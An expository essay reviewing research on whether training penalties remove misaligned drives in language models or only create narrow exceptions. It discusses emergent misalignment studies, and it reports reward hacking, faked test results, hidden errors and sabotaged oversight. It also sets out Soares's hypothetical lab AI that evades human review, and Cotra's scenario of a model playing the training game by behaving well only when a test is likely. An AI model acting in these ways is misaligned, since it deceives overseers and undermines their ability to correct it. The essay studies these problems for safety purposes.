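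Later work has shown that which solution a model learns first depends on how quickly it can learn each one, as well as on how efficient each is once learned. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on modular division and found that some generalized immediately, although they had more than enough capacity to memorize the data. Models began to memorize first at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing. Memorizing took longer when the data would fill more of a model's capacity. Song and Ye's fitted formula gives about 3,100 passes through the data when they fill half the capacity, and about 15 when they fill 2 percent.

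This finding weakens the argument that diverse training would change the drive itself. Penalty data would fill only a tiny part of a large language model's capacity, so the model might learn exceptions quickly even if one general change would be more efficient in the end. More data did help in these experiments, though. For the largest datasets, no model size memorized first in all ten runs.

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) found that more data can also delay learning a general rule. Its transformers learned to fill in the score matrices used to align DNA sequences, and each answer ended in four random bits that the model could only memorize. As the dataset grew, memorizing the bits took longer, which fits the theory of Varma and colleagues. But past an intermediate size, learning the general rule also took longer. Multiplication showed no slowdown, so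 the effect depends on the task. Adding contexts could therefore make a shared change more efficient than exceptions and still delay it.

### Bad medical advice

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison of a general change with a narrow one in a language model, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples makes it behave badly more broadly. One of their models said that doctors should perform unnecessary surgery for extra money, and others praised AI rule over humans or made extremely sexist claims.

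A chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions. It also gave misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions unrelated to medicine.

Producing a model that was bad only at medicine turned out to be hard, and mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't achieve it. What worked was a KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

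KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are identical. Soligo and colleagues computed it between the original model's answers and the fine-tuned model's answers on subjects such as finance, multiplied it by a large coefficient and added it to the loss. The model could then change its medical answers without this penalty, but changing its answers on the other subjects increased the loss. It gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

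Some models trained with a weaker KL penalty also gave no misaligned answers to those questions, but broad misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the models' learned parameter change. These models had learned the general change, but too weakly for it to affect their answers. Penalties might similarly weaken a drive just enough for an AI to pass a behavioral test, without removing the drive.

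Soligo and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions of three kinds: a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity at one layer. Adapters are small trainable matrices added to a model whose own parameters stay frozen. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions of change it can contain.

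To compare how large a change each solution required, the researchers rescaled each learned change to a range of norms and measured the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss. Even at its best norm, each narrow solution had a higher loss than the general solution of the same kind.

They tested stability by mixing noise into each learned change x:

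x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

Here y is random and perpendicular to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

In another test, the researchers trained models to learn the narrow solution, then removed the KL penalty and continued training on the same bad medical advice. Both the steering vector and the adapters returned to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned. Adding the KL penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow, though this took strong additional pressure. The version of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* presented at ICLR 2026 again reports that the general solution has lower loss and is more robust. It also reports that this solution has more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pretraining.

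Another group looked for a training schedule that would avoid the general solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, presented at ICML in 2026, tried 29 ways of varying the learning rate for one model and one subject. None produced better behavior on other subjects with a similar or lower training loss.

Training without a KL penalty did produce a narrow solution when there were very few training examples. The rank-1 adapter stayed narrow after repeated training on about 4 distinct examples, though 5 were sometimes enough for broad misalignment. For the rank-32 adapter, the limit was between 15 and 25. These models are poor examples of a narrow solution, because they gave bad medical advice much less often and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. But the numbers fit the break-even rule, since a few examples are easy to treat as special cases and a larger adapter has room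 for more of them.

### What a condition costs

In an online discussion of the 2025 results, one of the researchers suggested a reason the narrow solution performs worse. A narrow model needs a condition such as "only if the question is medical". Sometimes that condition misfires, and the model assigns a tiny probability to the bad answer in the training data. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, one such failure can outweigh many small improvements.

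Suppose a general model gives every bad answer in the data a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is 0.105. A narrow model gives 99 of 100 answers a probability of 0.95 but gives the last one only 0.0001. That answer has a loss of 9.2, which raises the narrow model's average to 0.143.

A reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. When in doubt, a model could treat a question as medical, and this wouldn't lead it to suggest inviting Hitler to dinner. Another participant answered that doubt alone would hurt the model's performance in training. Jaw pain might be a medical or a dental matter, and a model that is only 95 percent sure it is medical has to lower its confidence in the bad answer. If this is right, models should give bad advice less confidently as questions look less medical. No one in the discussion had tested this prediction.

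The objection seems stronger for penalties than for medical advice. Chats, coding tasks and tasks with tools look so different that a model can probably tell them apart with almost no errors, so an exception for one of them would rarely misfire. Exceptions should misfire more often when the contexts are harder to tell apart, such as flattery about an essay and flattery about a cover letter.

Another objection is that the KL penalty gave the narrow model an additional goal, which usually makes a model somewhat worse at the original one. The narrow model's higher loss on medical questions therefore doesn't prove that every narrow solution would have a higher loss. The return to the general solution is better evidence, because it happened after the KL penalty was removed, when the model had only the medical data to fit.

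The data may also have favored a general solution. GPT-4o had written the bad advice in response to a short instruction that asked for subtle harm. One participant thought that a model could learn something like this instruction more easily than the same instruction with a condition attached. They also reported from experience that changing a model's personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as answering well only when the user gives a password. This supports the premise for arbitrary exceptions, but it may not apply to contexts the model already recognizes, such as "coding task".

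### How far the general change reaches

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the general solution applies very broadly. They fine-tuned six models on bad advice or insecure code and tested them on 822 ordinary prompts that left room for a harmful answer. Before the fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the model's internal representation. Answers tended to be less harmful the farther the prompt was from that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

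The format of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. They also extracted the internal direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers in each model. The directions were similar for medical and financial advice but nearly unrelated for medical advice and insecure code.

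The comparison between one general change and many exceptions still holds for medical questions, but these results suggest that a general change may reach fewer contexts. If a shared change mostly affects contexts that the model represents similarly, developers would need one for each cluster of contexts, and the total would be several times G. That would still be less than the total for a separate exception in every context if the clusters are large.

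Measured by KL divergence, the narrow solution in the medical experiment was the smaller change. The general solution diverged from the original model about twice as much, even on medical questions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs, tends toward solutions that stay close to the original model by this measure, while fine-tuning on fixed answers can end up much farther away. Since many penalties take the form of negative rewards, they might favor narrow changes more than Soligo's fine-tuning did.

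Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test this, and one result suggests the effect is limited. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces broad misalignment to features that resemble a character's personality, and reports that the misalignment also appeared after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice.

### Installing a trait and removing one

These experiments all installed a trait, but the argument from diverse training is about removing one. Some evidence suggests that removing a trait is even easier. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built a grid of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment learned in one cell of the grid spread mostly to prompts with the same task. But retraining the misaligned models on good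 answers from almost any single cell brought misalignment close to zero everywhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice became aligned again after 40 good examples, and further bad examples no longer misaligned it. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also found that after later training on good data, a model can still be misaligned when particular cues are present.

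Even a complete recovery would be weak evidence about how penalties affect older drives. The misalignment in these studies came from a brief fine-tuning run, and the retraining returned the model to behavior that much longer training had established. If a drive toward flattery had developed over the whole of a model's training, the brief penalties would have to change established behavior rather than restore it.

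Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped using the other half, but their internal representations of those rules stayed nearly unchanged and began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training. The models could still interpret the dropped rules when they appeared in the input.

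The gradient suppressed the behavior, while the representations decayed because noise in the updates slowly moved the parameters. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes about 10 times as many steps, and the representations take about 100 times as many to decay. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation between the two processes in a model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

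A model can represent a behavior without being driven to produce it. For example, it needs to represent flattery to recognize it in a novel, and developers would have no reason to erase that representation. Still, the experiment shows that a behavior can disappear long before the mechanism behind it changes.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular facts, shows exceptions more directly. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models facts about fictional authors in one language, trained them to forget those facts in the same language, and then tested them in other languages. Three methods each removed at least 97 percent of what the model had gained in the training language. Removal reached 90 percent in only 18 to 71 percent of the other languages, depending on the method. The method that carried over to the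 most languages often pushed the correct answer below its level in a model that had never learned it.

In one case, the training used questions in Hindi written in Roman letters. The probability of the correct answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. For the same question in Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Learning hadn't spread evenly across languages either, so learning and forgetting differ in degree. Facts may also behave differently from drives. But the Hindi result is what an exception would look like, and it arose even though the question was the same in both scripts.

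Removing a trait may be harder than installing it, because a single mechanism can produce the trait and removal requires weakening every mechanism that does. If a model flatters partly to please the user and partly because it imitates polite reviews, strengthening either mechanism would increase the flattery, but weakening one would leave the other in place.

The other reason is that a condition's misfires can add less loss when the behavior being removed is common. In the medical example, a misfire produced a large loss because the original model gave the bad answer an extremely low probability. A model that often flatters usually gives honest answers some probability too. Suppose developers train it on honest answers, its condition again misfires once in a hundred times, and the original model gives the honest answer a probability of one in five. The loss on a misfire is then 1.6 instead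 of 9.2, and the conditional model's average loss falls to 0.067, below the unconditional model's 0.105. If developers use a negative reward instead, a misfire incurs at most the fixed penalty. The argument that favored the general solution in the medical experiment can therefore favor exceptions when the aim is to remove a common behavior.

Researchers could test this by running the medical experiment in reverse. They would start with a model that already flatters in many contexts and penalize the flattery in some of them. They could force a narrow fix by adding a KL penalty on the remaining contexts, then compare its norm, loss and resistance to noise with those of a fix that spreads. If the narrow fix turned into the general one after they removed the KL penalty, that would support the third premise for removing a drive, whereas the current evidence supports it only for installing one.

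## Whether one drive lies behind the different behaviors

The calculations so far assumed that a single drive produced all the flattery. This assumption is the first premise of the reply from diverse training, and it is harder to defend when the penalized behaviors are less alike. A model might flatter users, fake test results when its code fails, and hide errors it finds in its earlier answers. A person would probably call all three dishonest, but the model may have no single part that corresponds to dishonesty.

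### What flattery, faked tests and hidden errors might share

Flattery, faked results and silence about errors might share a motive, meaning an outcome that the model tends to bring about in many situations. If training rewarded the model whenever people rated it highly, the model may have acquired a motive to be judged well, which all three behaviors would serve.

The behaviors might instead come from one persona, a character the model has learned to play. Language models learn to predict text by and about all kinds of people, so they can write like a careful scientist or like a con man. If a model's ordinary answers come partly from a con man persona, it will flatter, fake and conceal because con men in its training text do. It may also give reckless investment tips, even where these don't raise its ratings.

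Another possibility is that all three behaviors depend on a general reasoning ability, such as predicting what a reader will believe or finding the easiest way to pass a check. The model also needs this ability to explain a proof or fix a bug.

Finally, the behaviors might all get past the same filter, a mechanism that blocks certain answers near the end of the model's computation. Refusals can depend on such a mechanism. If the filter is weak, flattery, faked results and concealment all reach the user, even if they have nothing else in common.

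Only a motive or a persona counts as a drive for this argument, because weakening either one would reduce all three behaviors and leave most of the model's useful work intact. Penalties that weakened the reasoning ability would make the model worse at its job, and strengthening the filter would leave in place whatever produces the dishonest answers.

### Behind the refusal filter

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) describes a filter of this kind. It reports that early layers represent whether a prompt is harmful and later layers pass on a harmfulness signal. A small set of neurons in the final layer then uses this signal to either let the harmful answer through or produce a refusal.

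Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for what produces the harmful answers once a model stops refusing. They collected such answers from jailbroken models, whose refusals they had bypassed, and gave every parameter W a score:

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss on the harmful answer. Setting W to zero changes this loss by roughly −I(W), so the harmful answer depends on parameters with strongly negative scores. For example, a parameter of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, and setting it to zero raises the loss by about 0.1. The researchers set the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, except any that mattered for ordinary tasks.

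The researchers needed to remove only 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, to sharply reduce harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. The parameters they identified from requests for malware also supported hate speech and instructions for physical harm, but had almost no overlap with the parameters for answering trivia questions. When the researchers disabled refusal as well, the model often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, so removing the parameters had done more than strengthen refusal.

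This is good evidence that different harmful answers share a cause, but the cause is probably not a drive. The removed parameters help the model write malware when a user asks for it, which doesn't show that the model is inclined to write malware unasked. Emergent misalignment is closer to a drive, because it includes harmful suggestions in reply to harmless questions. Removing the parameters for harmful answers did not prevent it. Orgad and colleagues found a different small set of parameters that contributed to it. They identified this set using bad advice on one subject, removed it from the original model, and then fine-tuned that model on bad advice about another subject. The model often became less misaligned than it would have with those parameters in place, though it could still learn to give bad advice on the second subject.

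The experiments also help show whether penalties change anything behind the filter. The researchers tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. In versions from before preference optimization, removing parameters worked mainly by increasing refusals. From that stage onward, the effect went beyond refusals. Preference optimization trains a model to favor a better answer over a worse one, so it includes a penalty. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training concentrates harmful behavior in a smaller, more separable set of parameters, though they note that further training of any kind might contribute. This mildly supports the reply from diverse training. However, the ability to produce harmful answers remained, and brief fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored it even after the researchers had removed the parameters.

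### A toxic persona and its relatives

The best evidence for a drive comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which a team at OpenAI presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. After the team fine-tuned a model on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. It is easier to imagine a character who would give both kinds of advice than a motive that both would serve.

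To look for such a character, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. Using 44 test prompts, they compared the features' average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or code, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then added each of these features' directions to the original model's activity and chose the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models' activity made those models less misaligned.

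The strongest of the ten features, named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the comparison. Reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice through reinforcement learning sometimes referred to such a character in their written reasoning, for instance as "AntiGPT". The feature existed before the fine-tuning, so training only had to strengthen it. Penalties in many contexts might weaken this sort of feature.

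But the ten features don't describe one character. Several concern sarcasm, and their directions are more similar than random ones but not identical. Adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas adding a satire feature did cause factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

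In an experiment closer to the example of faked tests, the team trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, and the change was more limited. The models became more deceptive, hallucinated more and were more likely to sabotage oversight, but they scored zero on the general test of misalignment. Faking test results and hiding errors may therefore share a cause that doesn't make a model broadly malicious. That cause may still be partly linked to broad malice, since the toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating models too.

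*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports results that are hard to explain with a persona that is equally active on every prompt. A model's internal activity on a test prompt before fine-tuning predicted 22 to 52 percent of the variation in how well aligned its answer was afterwards. When the model represented the test and training prompts more similarly, fine-tuning also changed its activity on the two sets in more similar directions. If a persona is responsible, some prompts must activate it more than others, and penalties on prompts that activate it only weakly would put little pressure on it.

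### Correlations among alignment tests

If one drive produced many bad behaviors, models with a strong form of that drive should do badly on tests of all those behaviors. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues checked this for 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. They used 33 tests of behaviors such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (cheating to get a high score). For each pair of tests, they computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

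The average correlation over all pairs of tests was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random 10,000 times, 95 percent of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the correlation is weak. At that level, the models' order on one test accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in their order on the other. Some pairs were much more strongly correlated, including two tests of sycophancy. But two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, were not strongly correlated, although both are supposed to measure the same kind of cheating.

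Jagadeesh and colleagues also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation among the models. It accounted for 28.2 percent. This sounds like much stronger evidence for a common cause, but with so few models a large first component can arise by chance. In the shuffled data it usually accounted for 15.3 to 20.8 percent. If all 33 tests were correlated with one another at exactly 0.107, the first component in a very large sample of models would account for only

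(1 + 32 × 0.107) / 33 ≈ 13 percent

The rest of the 28.2 percent probably comes from the small sample and from groups of tests that agree more closely among themselves.

Ability also explains some of the agreement. For example, a model that knows more makes fewer false claims, whatever its motives. After the researchers removed the part of each score predictable from science, mathematics and coding tests, the average correlation fell to 0.063, but the first component remained about as large, at 28.8 percent. They could also predict how the models would rank on one test from the other 32, with an average correlation of 0.288, or 0.165 after adjusting for ability.

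Jagadeesh and colleagues treat these results as evidence of shared structure among these 13 models only. One company built all of them, and scores on unrelated behaviors could have risen together because later models presumably benefited from improvements in several kinds of safety training. But a shared drive could exist and still produce weak correlations if the tests are noisy or the drive is about equally strong in all the models. Comparing different models can't settle what causes the behaviors within any one of them. To find that out, researchers have to change something in a model and see what else changes, as the same team did by training models on beneficial behavior.

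### The same rate of misalignment, different behaviors

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made changes of this kind on a larger scale, though toward worse behavior. They fine-tuned 8 open models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, which gave them 104 fine-tuned models. Their benchmark, EMERGE, tests eight behaviors separately, among them deception, sycophancy, hallucination and discrimination, and leaves out questions on the subjects covered in the fine-tuning. If a model showed a behavior at rate r before the fine-tuning and r′ after it, the shift is

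Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

An increase from 60 to 80 percent is a shift of 0.5, because the rate rose by half the amount it could have.

Most earlier studies summarize a model's misalignment as a single rate, often based on eight general questions. In 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models, both models had identical rates on those questions, but the typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one of the eight behaviors. That is about four times the difference that the choice of test items would produce. Models trained on wrong mathematics averaged a rate of zero on the general questions, although their deception had shifted by 0.31.

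The single rate explained the least variation in deception (28 percent) and sycophancy (43 percent), the two behaviors most like those in the example. It explained 76 to 79 percent of the variation in abusive content, hallucination and hostility to humans. Sycophancy shifted by 0.25 on political questions but by only 0.005 on items where the user doubted an answer and asked whether the model was sure. A model can apparently become more agreeable about politics without becoming much more likely to abandon a correct answer, so even "flattery" may cover more than one drive.

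EMERGE also provides evidence for a common cause. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers shifted the five other behaviors the researchers could still measure by an average of 0.33. In a principal component analysis of all 104 fine-tuned models, one component that rose with all eight behaviors explained 77.5 percent of the variation. Deception was the main exception and dominated the second component, which explained another 9.8 percent.

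The 77.5 percent figure probably overstates how much the behaviors share. Before the analysis, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile, which left the differences between models trained on the same data. Those differences were large. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of the Qwen model's unusual architecture untouched. If fine-tuning affects some models more than others, all eight behaviors will rise together even if each has a separate cause.

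Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on good answers, usually to the same prompts. Deception fell by 0.114 on average, while sycophancy didn't change. Separate causes would explain the difference, although none of this training was designed to remove a drive. Before any fine-tuning, the models already contradicted facts that they knew or that the prompt had supplied in 40 to 70 percent of the deception scenarios. At least some of the deception therefore came from something other than a persona that the bad data had strengthened.

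### Deception without a deceptive part

Nate Soares made a more fundamental objection in 2023. He argued that an AI can be deceptive even if none of its individual thoughts is deceptive. This can happen when deceiving people would help the AI reach its goals and the AI has a general ability to notice and use helpful facts.

Soares illustrated this with an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory. Its training has penalized deception so thoroughly that it automatically cuts off any line of thought that leads there. The AI notices that long instructions cause long delays at the lab. This happens because people review the instructions, but the AI can't consider how to avoid review, since those thoughts get cut off. It only notices that its reasoning keeps stalling. So it tries a method that has worked on many other problems, translating the situation into an abstract graph and searching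 the graph for a solution. The solution it finds is to send a dozen or so much smaller requests first, then send the long instructions on a particular weekday. This gets around the reviewers without the AI having any thought that its training taught it to avoid.

Developers could try to extend the block to abstract graphs, but this might damage the AI's ability to plan routes or play strategy games. Soares called the story's details implausible but used it to argue that a capable AI has many ways to discover a useful fact, and that training can't block them all without making the AI less intelligent. He saw two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI with goals that deception would not actually serve, or they could ensure that it never combines its useful ways of thinking into a deceptive plan. He thought the second would require a much better understanding of the AI's mind than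 people who rely on penalties expect to need.

The model that fakes test results could do something similar. After enough penalties, it no longer edits the results. But if it still aims for a report in which every test passed, it might use its ordinary skill at choosing tests to pick ones its faulty code can pass. This is again the nearest unblocked strategy, except that the model finds it through general problem solving.

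Someone who accepts the reply from diverse training could object that Soares's story assumes its conclusion. In the story, training blocks certain thoughts but leaves the AI's goal alone, and whether varied penalties do this is the question at issue. The objection has some merit. However, the AI's goal in the story is to get experiments done without delay, which is what the developers want, so penalties that removed it would also make the AI useless. The AI lacks a motive to keep its overseers informed that is strong enough to compete with that goal.

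Online replies to Soares discussed this possibility. One commenter asked whether punishing deceptive motives and rewarding helpful ones would give an AI a desire to be helpful that it endorses on reflection, or something more like an unwanted urge that it would regard as external to itself and might try to work around. The commenter did not claim to know. Another commenter agreed that deception arises when it serves a goal and nothing inside the AI prevents it from finding and carrying out the plan. He thought this made the problem much more a matter of degree in practice. A third argument was that developers who could reliably steer an AI's objectives would not need to deal with deception separately.

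### Motives tied to situations

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022 mainly to explain how people acquire values, more easily allows for a competing motive of this kind. According to the theory, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, especially in similar situations. For example, a small child who tastes juice becomes more likely to reach for it the next time they see it. With experience, the same influence can also shape plans, such as walking to the kitchen to get juice. Turner and Pope call each of these influences a shard. An adult has many shards. Different situations activate different ones, and behavior depends on how the active shards combine.

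If AI systems learn in a similar way, the three behaviors in the example could have developed separately. The model might flatter because users gave high ratings to compliments, fake results because a program rewarded passing tests, and hide errors because graders preferred confident answers. These shards would look like one dishonest drive only because all three rewards could be earned dishonestly. A penalty would mainly affect the shards that were active when the model received it.

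Shard theory also offers an answer to Soares. Honesty could be a shard too, and training in enough situations could make it active almost everywhere. It would then affect which plans the model looks for, including plans it works out in an abstract graph, if the model still recognizes what those plans would do to people. But a shard that only responds to familiar kinds of lying would fail in the same way as the block in Soares's story. It is also uncertain whether a more capable AI would keep its many motives in balance or come to favor a few.

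The different profiles in EMERGE fit shard theory and a set of overlapping personas equally well. Without an independent way to identify shards, shard theory can explain almost any profile. Some evidence counts against a strict version of the theory, in which each motive operates only in the situations that produced it. Sycophantic training data made models worse in five other ways, and OpenAI's models mentioned goblins even without the personality prompt under which they had been rewarded for doing so. If language models have shards, many of them must affect behavior well beyond the situations that produced them.

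### What many varied penalties would do

Suppose developers penalize flattery and faking test results in many contexts but never penalize hiding errors. The possible causes of these behaviors then lead to different predictions about the training and about whether the AI will still hide errors.

| What the behaviors share | Likely effect of the penalties | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| One motive, such as being judged well | The motive weakens | Become less common |
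| One persona, such as a con man | The persona weakens | Become less common, as does other behavior typical of the persona |
| Nothing, because each has its own motive | The motives for flattery and faking weaken | Stay about as common |
| A general reasoning ability | Familiar forms of flattery and faking stop | May continue, and new forms may appear as ability grows |
| A late-stage filter | The filter blocks more answers | Decline only where the filter recognizes them |

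Several motives would also raise the number of contexts that developers need. In the earlier illustration, penalties in N contexts left a²/(N + a²) of a single drive, where *a* measures how much easier exceptions are to learn. If K separate motives each lie behind an equal share of the contexts, only N/K contexts put pressure on each motive, and the part that remains is

a² / (N/K + a²)

With 100 contexts and *a* equal to 1, about 1 percent of a single drive remains, compared with 9 percent of each of ten motives. With *a* equal to 10, the figures are 50 and 91 percent, and reducing all ten motives to a tenth of their strength would take 9,000 contexts, compared with 900 for a single drive. An eleventh motive that never came up in training would keep its full strength.

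The results from EMERGE and the persona features suggest something between one drive and a separate motive for every behavior. In that case, penalizing flattery and faking would probably reduce how often the model hides errors, but less than penalizing that behavior directly. Developers could check whether a filter caused the decline by disabling the filter, as Orgad and colleagues did with refusal. If the model then hid errors as often as before, the penalties would have left its drive unchanged. Soares's objection is harder to test directly, because a model that shows no deception today may just be unable to find the next form of it.

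## Other common fixes: recognizing when penalties apply

The AI in Soares's story got around its training without knowing that it was doing so. A model might also learn when penalties are likely and hold back only then. If it learned the rule "don't flatter when this looks like a test", it would avoid every penalty, in ten contexts or in ten thousand, without any change to its drive. The fourth premise of the reply assumes that no such common fix is as easy to learn as a change to the drive. Adding contexts increases the number of separate exceptions a model would have to learn, but a rule about tests covers each new test without further learning, just as a weaker drive would.

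Graders can penalize only the flattery they notice. An AI that learns "don't flatter where a grader would notice" therefore avoids as many penalties as one that learns "don't flatter", and it scores higher if unnoticed flattery raises its ratings.

### Penalties that teach patience

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, developed this objection in *Without specific countermeasures*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of computer tasks, with human judgments as a central source of reward. Because people have biases and make mistakes, Alex earns more reward by sometimes telling them what they want to hear than by always being honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

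Suppose Magma's researchers catch Alex bypassing the company's security. They give that action a large negative reward, find and penalize similar actions in past records, and build new scenarios that might tempt Alex to do it again. Cotra expects detectable bad behavior to fall dramatically. But she argues that the policy earning the most reward would then be to avoid any bad action that people could plausibly punish later. Alex could still gain reward from an action that left people unable to punish it, so penalizing warning signs would favor waiting for a chance to take one.

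Cotra accepts that more varied training can remove some wrong lessons. In one experiment, an agent was trained to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow during training, and the agent later went after yellow objects instead of gems. If the gems had come in many colors, their shape would have been the most obvious thing they had in common. Cotra also accepts that the biases of very different raters might partly cancel out. However, no amount of variety would make Alex forget that people are training it, because that is true in every training situation.

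According to Cotra, more varied training could even make things worse. In narrow training, a model can do well with a few simple habits, and honesty might be one of them. In training full of unusual situations, fixed habits fail more often, and a model does better by working out what will earn reward in each case. The argument for diverse training relies on pressure toward one general solution, but here that solution would be to seek reward.

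The essay *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* applies this concern to almost every reward function in the research literature on reinforcement learning and language models. It predicts that these reward functions will eventually produce AI that pretends to be docile while looking for chances to misbehave. The prediction applies to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

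### A rule that has to be learned

These arguments describe a policy that would earn high reward, but they don't show that training would find it. The model would have to learn to recognize tests accurately enough to avoid most penalties, and to hold back its flattery when it recognizes one. Early in training it may be unable to do either, so the first penalties may weaken the drive before the model can follow such a rule.

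Cotra discusses a version of this reply that compares AI to children. Adults teach children not to steal while they are easy to catch, and most grow up averse to theft even when nobody is watching. Cotra did not find this persuasive for AI, and expected complete honesty to earn significantly less reward than playing the training game, because raters have large blind spots. If so, the rest of training would steadily push against an early lesson in honesty. So the disagreement is partly about how often graders reward the behavior that developers want to remove.

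A rule about tests can also fail when the model doesn't recognize a test. The model then flatters and receives a penalty, which puts pressure on the drive again. This pressure weakens as the model gets better at recognizing tests. If it misses one test in a hundred, it is penalized in only about one in a hundred, and part of each penalty's effect may be to improve its recognition of tests.

The opposite mistake is to treat ordinary use as a test, and developers can encourage it by staging situations in which misbehavior only appears to be safe. Suppose that flattery gains the model 1 unit of reward when nobody penalizes it and costs c units in a test. A model that maximizes expected reward, and assigns probability p to being in a test, flatters only if (1 − p) is greater than p·c, which means

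p < 1/(1 + c)

If c is 99, the model holds back unless it is more than 99 percent sure that nobody is testing it. Its drive would remain intact, but it would behave well almost everywhere except in the cases where it can be most certain. Cotra's example is a security flaw that an AI can recognize only because it knows things about computer hardware that no human knows, so no human could have planted the flaw as a trap.

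Successful safety training does little to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose researchers keep training away the bad behaviors they find, similar ones don't come back, and eventually the researchers find none. Cotra points out that they would see these results whether the model had better motives or had learned to anticipate safety tests.

### When other contexts reward the drive

The flattery illustration had no rewards for flattery and no cue that marked the penalized contexts. Adding either one shows how much it can protect a drive.

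Suppose training penalizes flattery in N contexts, as before, and rewards it in K others, perhaps because the users who rate the answers there enjoy it. Flattery must fall from 1 to 0 in the N contexts and stay at 1 in the K contexts. If the drive changes by d, each penalized context needs an exception of −(1 + d) to remove the rest of the flattery. Each rewarded context needs an exception of −d to restore what it lost. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares,

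d² + N·(1 + d)² + K·d²

and this sum is smallest at

d = −N / (N + K + 1)

With 20 penalized contexts and no rewarded ones, the drive shrinks by 95 percent. With 20 penalized and 180 rewarded, it shrinks by only 10 percent. Flattery still disappears from all 20 penalized contexts, but almost all of this correction consists of exceptions for those contexts.

To remove half of the drive, developers would need 181 penalized contexts to set against the 180 rewarded ones. They could get nearly the same result with the original 20 penalized contexts by correcting the ratings in 160 of the rewarded contexts so that they no longer favored flattery. In this illustration, at least, stopping the rewards for a drive is much more efficient than outnumbering them with penalties.

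### A cue in every penalized context

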